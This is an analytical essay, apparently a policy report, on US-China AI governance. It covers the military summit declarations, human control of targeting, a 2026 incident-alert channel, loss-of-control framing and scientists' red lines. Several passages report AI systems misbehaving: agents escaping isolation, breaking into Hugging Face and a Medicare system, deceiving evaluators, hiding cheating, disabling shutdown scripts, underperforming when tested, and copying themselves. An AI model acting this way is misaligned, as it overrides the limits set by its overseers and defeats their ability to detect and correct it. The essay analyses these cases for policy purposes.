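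According to Bot Mutiny's summary, China was among the countries willing to accept a new protocol. China was therefore more open to binding rules than the United States, even though it had refused the 2024 Seoul declaration and the United States had signed it. China's narrow definition and American policy both help to explain this. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and some countries opposed to a treaty argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. An American official can believe that humans should approve major operations and still oppose a treaty that limits what each drone may do.

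### Who signed the summit declarations

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024 and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. None of their declarations is binding. China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 "Call to Action", the United States alone endorsed the 2024 "Blueprint for Action", and neither endorsed the 2026 "Pathways to Action", according to RSIS. (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story, has China outside the 2023 text as well, but DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* agrees with RSIS.)

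Support has fallen generally since more than 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 countries, including Britain, France and Pakistan.

The A Coruña text omits the Seoul clause on nuclear weapons (quoted in part in Fortune, 2024). RSIS says it was left out because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explanation fits China, but the United States, Britain and France had all accepted the clause in Seoul. The clause's removal also did not persuade China to join or the United States to stay. The new text mentions loss of control and "Artificial Superintelligence", but only as risks to consider.

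The next table places each of these agreements on the five levels, counting only what Washington and Beijing have both accepted.

| Agreement | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Matching statement | Both endorsed one text |
| Seoul, 2024 | None | China did not sign |
| Lima, 2024 | Matching statement | Both published the same sentence, without a definition |
| A Coruña, 2026 | None | Neither signed |
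| Beijing, May 2026 | Working channel | Officials later met, though not specifically about weapons |
| "Human control", September and November 2026 | Shared term | Xi and Bessent both use the idea, for different things |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | None confirmed | Trump's account, without a definition |
| "Major military actions", November 2026 | None confirmed | Bessent's account, absent from China's readout |
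| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Working body | Both take part, but they define the weapons differently |

No entry reaches the fifth level. Sullivan said that nobody was about to hand the nuclear decision to AI. If so, the Lima sentence may fall short because a government that was already keeping a human in charge had nothing to change.

### An officer with thirty seconds

Suppose software classifies a truck on a coastal road as a missile launcher preparing to fire. An officer sees a blurred image, a confidence score of 92 per cent and a 30-second countdown, and can approve or reject the strike.

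When a targeting system scores a truck as a likely target, the officer who formally decides whether to strike may have no time to find out whether the truck is only carrying water pipes, and can do little except trust or distrust the score. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The decision to fire was the crew's, but they had only about a minute to make it. They fired, and both airmen died.

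The pace of a campaign can weaken human control even if the rules stay the same. The US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to media investigations in the Guardian's report, which Bot Mutiny cites. Nine officers working without a pause could approve them all if each decision took thirty seconds, but 167 would be needed if each took ten minutes.

The Lima sentence does not apply to the strike on the truck, because the strike is not nuclear. Bessent's versions allow it, since a human is involved and striking a single truck is not a major operation. China's definition also allows it, because the officer can say no. Under the Pentagon's directive, the answer depends on whether thirty seconds is enough time for an "appropriate" level of judgment. The A Coruña declaration comes closest to addressing this difficulty. Its signatories agreed that software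 should "support, not replace" human judgment, and that the human role should take account of training and fatigue. But they set no minimum, and neither the United States nor China signed.

Thirty seconds can be enough time for a person to review a target when the software has detected a missile flying towards a ship. Delay may kill the crew, and the software is unlikely to have mistaken a civilian object for a missile. This is a reason to treat missile defence separately from attacks on people and vehicles.

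If the truck did hold water pipes, an American court-martial might try the officer who pressed the button but not the commander who allowed only thirty seconds to decide. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In a Chinese unit, a Party committee is supposed to make important decisions collectively. It cannot meet in thirty seconds, so it would have to approve such strikes in advance. In both armies, the people who set the rules beforehand would effectively decide whether to strike.

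Human control depends largely on what the software does if the officer doesn't respond before time runs out. Software that holds fire requires a person to approve the attack, whereas software that fires gives the officer only a veto and little time to use it. American and Chinese negotiators could state this distinction in one sentence without revealing any secrets about their software, but no text that both governments have accepted includes it.

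## Misuse by third parties and warning of serious incidents

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It addresses the risk that someone outside either government could use AI to do great harm, or that an AI system could cause damage by accident and the victims could blame the other state. These concerns are narrower than the question of who controls an army's weapons.

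### Criminals, rival states and accidents

A criminal gang may use an AI model to break into hospital computer systems, and a terrorist group may use one to help make a pathogen. A government may use one to spy on a rival or prepare an attack on the rival's power grid. An AI agent may also enter a foreign network without being told to. This is not strictly misuse, but the network's owners may take it for an attack.

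Two governments can act against gangs or terrorists without judging each other's political systems, because neither has to defend those groups. China can want to keep nerve gas away from a cult without sharing American views on free speech. Analysts told ABC News that terrorist attacks using AI are a danger to both countries. Accidents are at least as easy to discuss, because the discussion is about what a machine did. Both sides also lose if a false alarm leads to a confrontation.

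Raising misuse by the other state has the opposite effect, because it accuses the government on the other side of the talks. It also quickly raises the question of how each country is governed. When American officials call Chinese AI surveillance misuse, they are objecting to the way the Communist Party rules. Chinese officials have a similar complaint. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports a warning from China's spy chief that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten ideological stability, though an American might regard some of the material he has in mind as news.

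The word "misuse" does not specify who is misusing AI. Xi's proposal in September that the two countries jointly guard against the abuse of AI could refer to abuse by gangs, governments or both. This ambiguity probably makes the proposal easier to endorse.

### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first intergovernmental talks on AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. American officials told reporters beforehand that they did not expect a joint result and would not negotiate over their technology controls.

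Both governments afterwards called the talks constructive and mentioned AI's benefits as well as its risks. The American statement also said that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese readout said that China had stated its firm position on American "restrictions and suppression" (限制打压) in AI. Neither account mentioned the other side's criticism.

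Each side had therefore named the other as the danger. The United States implied that China should change how it used AI, and China implied that the United States should stop withholding chips. Neither delegation had come to make such concessions. The talks might have gone more easily without the words "including by the PRC", since China was also worried about criminals and technical failures.

The delegations did not meet again before Biden left office, so the Geneva talks never became a working channel. The two readouts do not prove that the accusations were the reason. The officials had only planned to exchange views, which they did, and the American presidential election was then six months away.

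### From New York to Shenzhen

When Bessent met He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, he proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the day after the meeting that the two sides had kept export controls on chips out of the AI talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. By the end of the week, both governments had included the notification channel in their lists of results.

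Bessent later told Axios that the New York talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological threats. In Geneva, American officials had included the Chinese government among those who misused AI, but Bessent did not do so in his account of New York. China still wanted looser chip controls, which Roytburg listed among Xi's main requests in Washington that week, but the issue no longer took up the time set aside for AI.

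This is some of the better evidence that framing matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of framing. Nobody has shown that the Americans offered an incident channel in Geneva, or that China refused one. By 2026 the models were also far more capable, and the two governments were trying to protect a trade truce. Unlike the officials in Geneva, He Lifeng and Bessent could settle tariffs and AI in the same round of talks.

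The two governments still describe the purpose of their dialogue differently. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described it mainly as protection. According to The Straits Times, he said that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

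"Exchange" was more polite than the language he had used in the spring. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he told CNBC in May that he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and roll them out to the world. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been adapting his words to an audience that favours better relations.

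An exchange on testing could start with how engineers isolate a model during a test, how long they test it, and what result makes them delay a release. The tests themselves are harder to share. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, for example, needs an answer key that is itself dangerous. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. But China's summary of the dialogue did not list testing among its subjects, so for now the exchange is only an American expectation.

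It is not publicly known whether the round of the dialogue due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the round. Trump and Xi discussed AI at the summit on 19 November, but five days later Caixin still described the next round as due.

There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. In early October, a week after both governments had announced it, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He may have meant the detailed procedures. In November he still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, and neither government had published its threshold or staffing. The channel therefore still counts as a matching statement on the five-level scale.

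### The incidents that officials cite

Bessent cited an incident involving Kimi, a Chinese AI model, as a reason for China's interest. He told Axios that Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology". He thought Beijing had underestimated its own open models, which people anywhere can adapt.

That is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, and it suits the American argument that Chinese models are unsafe. The example also fits the talks less well than he implied, because Chinese security officials who learn that sensitive data has reached an American company may worry more about American spies than about terrorists. The incident could have made them both more willing to talk and more suspicious.

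In his CNBC interview in May, Bessent also described a sudden jump in the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and predicted similar gains from Google and OpenAI. He said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses in their software. This helps explain why a finance minister took up the subject, though Mythos had not attacked any of those banks.

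The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face may well have influenced American and Chinese officials, but the dates alone do not show that it did. OpenAI's chief executive described the attack to the UN Security Council the day before Trump and Xi met, but he does not speak for a government. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese sentences about the channel, and neither mentions any incident.

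### An American agent in a Chinese network

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally. Suppose another American company's agent did the same to a provincial health insurance database in China.

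The Chinese would probably notice first. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical networks in China must report serious incidents to the authorities within an hour. American AI companies have longer deadlines. A Californian law passed in 2025 gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. The law would probably not apply here because nobody was hurt. Bessent told Axios that federal reviews of new models were voluntary and that the laboratories had to accept responsibility.

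As Bessent describes the channel, each government warns the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In this case Washington would have the duty to warn Beijing, but might learn of the break-in from Beijing. So the channel also has to let a Chinese official ask whether an intruder is American, and the American who takes the call needs the authority to get an answer from every large AI company that night.

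Suppose the company finds the agent's activity in its logs on the third day, stops it and tells the Commerce Department. Officials must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. If the threshold were any unauthorised entry into a foreign network, they might send so many alerts that Chinese officials stopped reading them. If it were death or physical damage, they would not report this case, since the database kept running. But Chinese officials who found an American intruder among citizens' health records might well suspect espionage.

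The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar drafting problem in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The threshold depended on both the event and its likely effect on the other side. An AI version might cover any unauthorised entry by an AI system into critical networks that the other government could take for a state attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also looked to Cold War crisis contacts and pointed out that the United States and China have no common understanding of when to send a notice or how to respond to one.

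Even with a good definition, a government has a reason to keep quiet, because disclosing an incident is embarrassing. In the simplest model, it should send a warning when the chance that the other side will misread the incident, multiplied by the damage from a misreading, exceeds the harm from disclosure. If a crisis would be 200 times as bad as the embarrassment, the government should send a warning once the chance exceeds half a per cent. But the American officials know that the intrusion was an accident, so they may underestimate the chance that the other side will mistake it for an attack.

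The warning would also reveal to Beijing that an American company had a model capable of the break-in, perhaps one it had not yet announced. A full technical account would describe the software flaw the agent had used, which might still be unpatched in thousands of other networks. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), found that China's intelligence ministry gets access to flaws that companies must report to the Chinese government. American agencies also keep some flaws secret to exploit them. China's reply would in turn reveal how quickly its engineers had noticed the agent and what they could see of it.

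A short message could avoid most of this. It would include the time of the entry, the internet addresses the agent had used, and a statement that the company had stopped the agent and that nobody had ordered the entry. Chinese engineers could compare the time and addresses with their own logs and see whether the activity had ended, but they would have to take it on trust that nobody had ordered the entry.

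The case is harder if a customer in a third country runs a Chinese-made model that breaks into an American network. "Its models" could mean models built by a country's companies or models operated in that country, and China could not recall a model that anyone can download.

### The military hotline

The new channel is more like the lines that the United States and China already have than the nuclear hotline to which ChinaTechNews.com's headline likened it. The two governments set up a link between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. They have a mixed record of communicating in crises, both on those lines and through other contacts.

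| Date | Event | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | An American bomber hits the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin takes Bill Clinton's call a week later |
| April 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The American ambassador waits about twelve hours to see a senior Chinese official |
| October 2020 | American intelligence suggests that China fears an attack | General Mark Milley assures his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, that none is coming |
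| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels several sets of military talks |
| February 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China declines a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin |

The hotline between the United States and China worked, but Chinese officials did not always answer it. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that it had rung for hours in an empty room. In 2023 China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing has treated contact as something to withdraw in protest, even though Washington has wanted it most when relations were worst.

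Chinese officers may also be unable to say anything until the Party's leaders settle on a position, which can take days. Chinese officials have long objected that crisis arrangements make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, like a seat belt for a driver who ought to slow down. They could make the same objection to an AI channel that let American companies run risky tests and apologise afterwards.

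Milley's call succeeded under easier conditions. No incident had yet occurred, so neither general had to explain an injury or save face, and Li only had to listen. An AI channel would be more likely to work if officials used it often for minor matters, including tests, so that a call would not itself signal a crisis.

Putting economic officials in charge has some advantages, because Bessent and He Lifeng meet regularly and have other business that both want to continue. But neither man's office is an obvious place to receive a technical warning in the middle of the night.

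### When the intruder works for a government

Governments carry out many of the most serious cyberattacks themselves, so sceptics can fairly say that focusing on third parties avoids the main problem. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in American infrastructure networks, in some cases for at least five years. In October 2025 China accused America's National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time. A month later Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

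Third parties can also be hard to distinguish from states. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private Chinese company, showed that its staff had hacked foreign governments for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. If such a company's AI agent were caught in an American network, Beijing could use the incident channel to call the intrusion an accident or a crime.

Rivals can nevertheless reach agreements that leave espionage aside. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not restrict ordinary spying. They also set up a dialogue on cybercrime with its own hotline. The security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before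 the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The case is good evidence that the two governments can agree on such a limit, but not that they will keep to it.

Biological terrorism is a firmer basis for agreement, because China and the United States have both joined the treaty that bans biological weapons and neither would defend their use. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council put a ban on using AI to make these weapons first and the global alert system last. Washington and Beijing began with alerts. That was probably easier, since a promise to send warnings requires no inspection. But without any means of verification, each side has to judge the other's messages by its reputation.

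State hacking makes warnings about accidents more useful, because when it is common, governments are more likely to mistake other intruders for state spies. It also makes the warnings harder to believe. A government could protect its credibility by never using the warning channel to deny a real operation, even if it had to stay silent when the other side asked about one. Its intelligence agencies would have to accept that rule, and their rivals would learn something from each refusal to answer.

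Better defences do not depend on this trust. Bessent told Axios that the United States should "start worrying more about resilience and defense" as well as the race to build stronger models. A hospital that has patched its software is better protected against criminal gangs, foreign intelligence services and stray AI agents.

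## Loss of control, extinction and red lines

Someone who warns about loss of control may be making any of three claims: that people may fail to control an AI system, that the failure may be permanent, or that it may end in human extinction. The American and Chinese governments have both accepted the first claim in writing. They have been much more careful about extinction and have hardly mentioned permanence, which the scientists' argument largely depends on.

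OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, so control had failed. Hugging Face's engineers could still investigate the break-in, so the failure was temporary. A loss of control would be permanent if copies of a system spread to new computers faster than anyone could delete them, or if power grids came to depend on a system that nobody dared to switch off. People might live under such a system for centuries. Extinction would take something more, such as a system that killed people because they were in its way. Extinction could also happen without a loss of control, if a cult used an obedient model to design a disease.

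Two officials can agree on the chance of extinction through loss of control and still have reason to choose different policies. Suppose both put it at 1 per cent. The first expects a serious failure with a probability of 50 per cent, and thinks that 10 per cent of such failures would be permanent and 20 per cent of permanent failures would end in extinction. The second puts these figures at 5, 50 and 40 per cent. Multiplying either set gives 1 per cent. But the first official expects frequent, mostly reversible failures and so should pay for warning systems and repairs, while the second expects rare and often permanent failures and so should try to stop anyone from building the system.

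### What the official texts contain

The table shows where the claims appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both endorsed, and in the three versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

| | People may fail to control AI | The failure may be permanent | Humanity may die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | Absent | Absent, though "catastrophic" harm appears |
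| Framework 1.0, 2024 | AI may compete with humans for control (争夺控制权) | Absent | Absent |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | The same, after a sudden "leap" (跃迁) in intelligence | Absent from the passages on loss of control | Risks that "threaten the survival and development of humanity" (威胁人类生存发展) |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Agents' loss of control (智能体行为失控) is already a prominent risk | Absent from the preface and principles | Risks to human survival and development, listed with other harms |

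*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses mild wording. It states that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which makes loss of control sound like a technical fault. It also describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A catastrophe can kill a great many people without being permanent or causing extinction, so no government had to take a view on either. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister and host, had gone further in a speech the week before, citing a risk that "humanity could lose control of AI completely".

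China's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) comes from TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator. The last risk on its long list is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". The framework describes a system that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. It classifies this as an ethical risk and lists it just after AI's effects on attitudes to employment and childbearing. The only technical remedy it gives for this risk is emergency controls on AI in important sectors such as government and infrastructure, which would not address a model that escaped from a company's test computers.

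The official English version is also more alarming than the Chinese. In the English, "there is a risk" of all this happening, while in the Chinese it is only "not ruled out" (不排除), as translated in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024).

TC260 kept that hedge in version 2.0, released in September 2025, but strengthened almost all of the text around it. It added the sudden leap in intelligence and made "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) one of the framework's governing principles. Under this principle, developers and regulators should strictly guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival. The drafters did not use 灭绝 (*miejue*), a blunter Chinese word for extinction, in that passage. Even so, Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that the update had brought "existential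 risks" into policy, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

Version 2.0 added an appendix calling for humans to make the final decision at critical stages, and the committee suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework also introduced five grades of risk, the highest being "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written for European standards experts.

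TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, the day Trump called the danger a hoax. The framework no longer presents loss of control mainly as a matter of AI becoming self-aware. Citing industry reports, a boxed passage describes models that altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also asks whether AI that improves itself will develop faster than people can foresee or control, and promises to study "consensus norms" (共识性准则) for catastrophic risks.

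None of the versions is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use the third as a benchmark. Sheehan and Singer thought the second was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, because the regulator launched it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN a week later. That makes it better evidence of what Chinese officials think than a speech to foreigners would be, but weaker evidence of what they will do first, since loss of control was one of nearly thirty risks and control of political content had driven China's binding rules until then.

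Some of the same language has reached more practical documents. In guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, the regulator and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and asked developers to be able to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). CNA judges in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers still largely regard AI as a powerful technology that can be governed. The day before the third version appeared, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about a different danger, the threat that advanced American models pose to Chinese infrastructure.

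### How lost is lost?

The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is an everyday word that can also describe a skidding car or an unruly crowd. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military lawyer Li Qiang found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese literature. Li proposed calling an AI system out of control if it fails to operate according to human aims or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

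The "or" makes this definition so broad that even a chatbot that gives bad advice would count as out of control. Li's examples are broader still. One is the passage in version 2.0 on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is about terrorists obtaining information from an obedient model.

Many scientists who write in English mean something much narrower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired and to which China and the United States each nominated an expert, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under this definition, the loss must be permanent or close to it. A Chinese official may therefore report ten cases of *shikong* and an American researcher none, even when they agree on the facts.

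Li also suggested borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a government is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it finances or equips the group and helps to plan its operations. It has "effective control" over a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, a company would have overall control of an agent it had built, set a task and supervised. But agents choose most of their own steps, so nearly every agent would be out of effective control nearly all the time. The analogy is more useful for assigning blame after an accident than for deciding when to raise an alarm.

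### Scientists in both countries

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI that could end in extinction. The paper appeared in *Science*, and its co-authors include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. It argues that companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own, and that nobody knows how to make those goals reliably match human ones. A capable system with a harmful goal would have reason to win people's trust, gain money and computing power, and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to stop it. Human intervention might then no longer work. The paper calls on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

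Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang Ya-Qin was once president of the technology company Baidu. In June 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported Yao's warning of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been the most direct. In a July 2023 speech quoted by MIRI, he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction and that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. Zhang, Zeng, Bengio and Hinton had all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent.

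Their best-known critic in the United States is Yann LeCun of New York University, who shared a Turing Award with them and has called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." He argues that a wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence, and that engineers can build machines whose goals include firm limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton say they expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They think people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, restricted access and backup systems, even if a model's goals are imperfect.

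The break-in at Hugging Face bears on this dispute. A brief of 21 September 2026 from the UN's scientific panel described how OpenAI's agents escaped isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. The agents had a task, and rules and other people's computers were in the way. Nothing suggests that they wanted to dominate anyone. Harm without a drive for power fits the *Science* paper better than LeCun's argument. But Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the defenders noticed and responded with ordinary tools. The case is good evidence that control can fail, but it is no evidence that the failure would last. The problem is not limited to American models. In August, British government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had got round the limits of their test environment.

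Chinese sceptics less often argue that the danger is impossible. *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024), in The Economist, contrasted Yao and Zhang with people who care more about speed. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, has compared the importance of AI with that of the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite. The science minister, Yin Hejun, wrote that development was China's greatest source of security. Both men could accept that a superintelligent system could kill everyone and still favour speed, if they thought falling behind the United States was more likely and nearly as bad.

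Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, fits neither side. He wrote in 2018 that mainstream research was not heading towards AI with a mind of its own, and that serious researchers should not attempt it even if they could. Others see the whole debate as an American oddity. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (Cowhig, 2026), a blog post by an American translator, calls doomsday talk "a distraction" and recommends a Chinese Marxist's critique of the Silicon Valley thinkers who seem to welcome doomsday. Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, has called Anthropic's appeal for a slowdown a Cold War tactic. Even if this accusation about Anthropic's motive were true, it would not show that the warning was wrong.

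Superintelligence is at least a respectable subject in Chinese universities. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang et al., 2026), a report by philosophers and engineers at Fudan University on risk and ethics "in the age of superintelligence", appeared at the same Shanghai conference where Xi spoke of forestalling loss of control.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng from China, as well as Bengio and Hinton. Americans from opposing political camps also signed, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under Obama.

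The Chinese signatories took a clearer position than their government, which wants AI kept under control but has never proposed banning AI at any level of capability. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit Beijing, just as Bannon's did not commit Washington. Signatories also did not have to agree on why superintelligence should be delayed. One might fear extinction or mass unemployment, or simply not want a few companies to make so large a decision.

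The statement's wording has become awkward because, since September 2026, the White House has used "super intelligence" so broadly that a ban on it would also cover spam filters.

### What surveys can and cannot compare

Surveys that include both China and the United States usually find that Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In the 2019 World Risk Poll of more than 150,000 people in 142 countries, 9 per cent of respondents in China and 47 per cent in North America thought that machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of Americans agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

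Neither question was about catastrophe, so a person who thinks that AI will mostly help, but that it has a one in twenty chance of causing human extinction, would truthfully give the optimistic answer to both. The samples also differ. Ipsos interviews people online and warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population, which is less true of its American respondents. People in China may also answer cautiously when a stranger asks about a technology the Party promotes. If pollsters ask whether AI is "safe", translation could also skew the answers, because the Chinese word *anquan* would bring hackers and public order into the question.

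The largest surveys of researchers do include questions about extinction. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences. Asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median respondent said 5 per cent. In another group, whose question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. If the groups held similar views, the second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. Naming a particular cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely.

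Both questions also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show which of the two the researchers feared. An earlier survey by Grace's group, in 2016, did compare China with the United States, but on timing. The median respondent from China expected machines to outperform people at every task within 28 years, and the median American within 76. The group classified people by where they had taken their first degree, so a Peking University graduate who had worked in California for a decade would have counted as Chinese.

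### From forecasts to red lines

A red line is a behaviour or capability of an AI system that the parties agree never to allow. Officials who cannot agree on whether the chance of extinction is 10 per cent or nearly zero might still agree that no AI system should be able to copy itself across the internet. They can then discuss whether a particular system crosses the line, which can in principle be tested, instead of arguing about the future. They can also agree on a red line without giving their reasons, as in what Sunstein calls incompletely theorised agreements.

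The phrase "red line" has different associations in China and the United States. Chinese officials use 红线 for many kinds of limits, most famously the 1.8 billion *mu* (120 million hectares) of farmland that the country must keep. Americans are likely to remember Obama's warning to Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. Syria used them the next year and no American strike followed, so in Washington the phrase suggests a threat that nobody carries out.

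Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Hinton, agreed on five red lines after a meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Where judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | What counts as approval |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence "unduly" | How much is undue |
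| Assisting weapon development | "Substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Compared with what |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses" or similar harm | How large a loss |
| Deception | "Consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | How often |

The list is useful because it mentions no country, company or ideology. Two of its lines, on weapons and cyberattacks, cover dangers that governments already acknowledge. The others concern the system itself, which people can still switch off if it cannot copy itself, gather power or hide what it can do. These abilities are close to the steps in the *Science* paper by which a failure of control could become permanent.

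Chinese researchers soon tested the red line on self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan reported that an openly available model from Meta had made working copies of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90 per cent. The researchers had told the models to do it and supplied the software that let them act on a computer. Whether the models crossed the line depends on how one reads it, because they were plainly able to copy themselves but did so with human approval and some human help.

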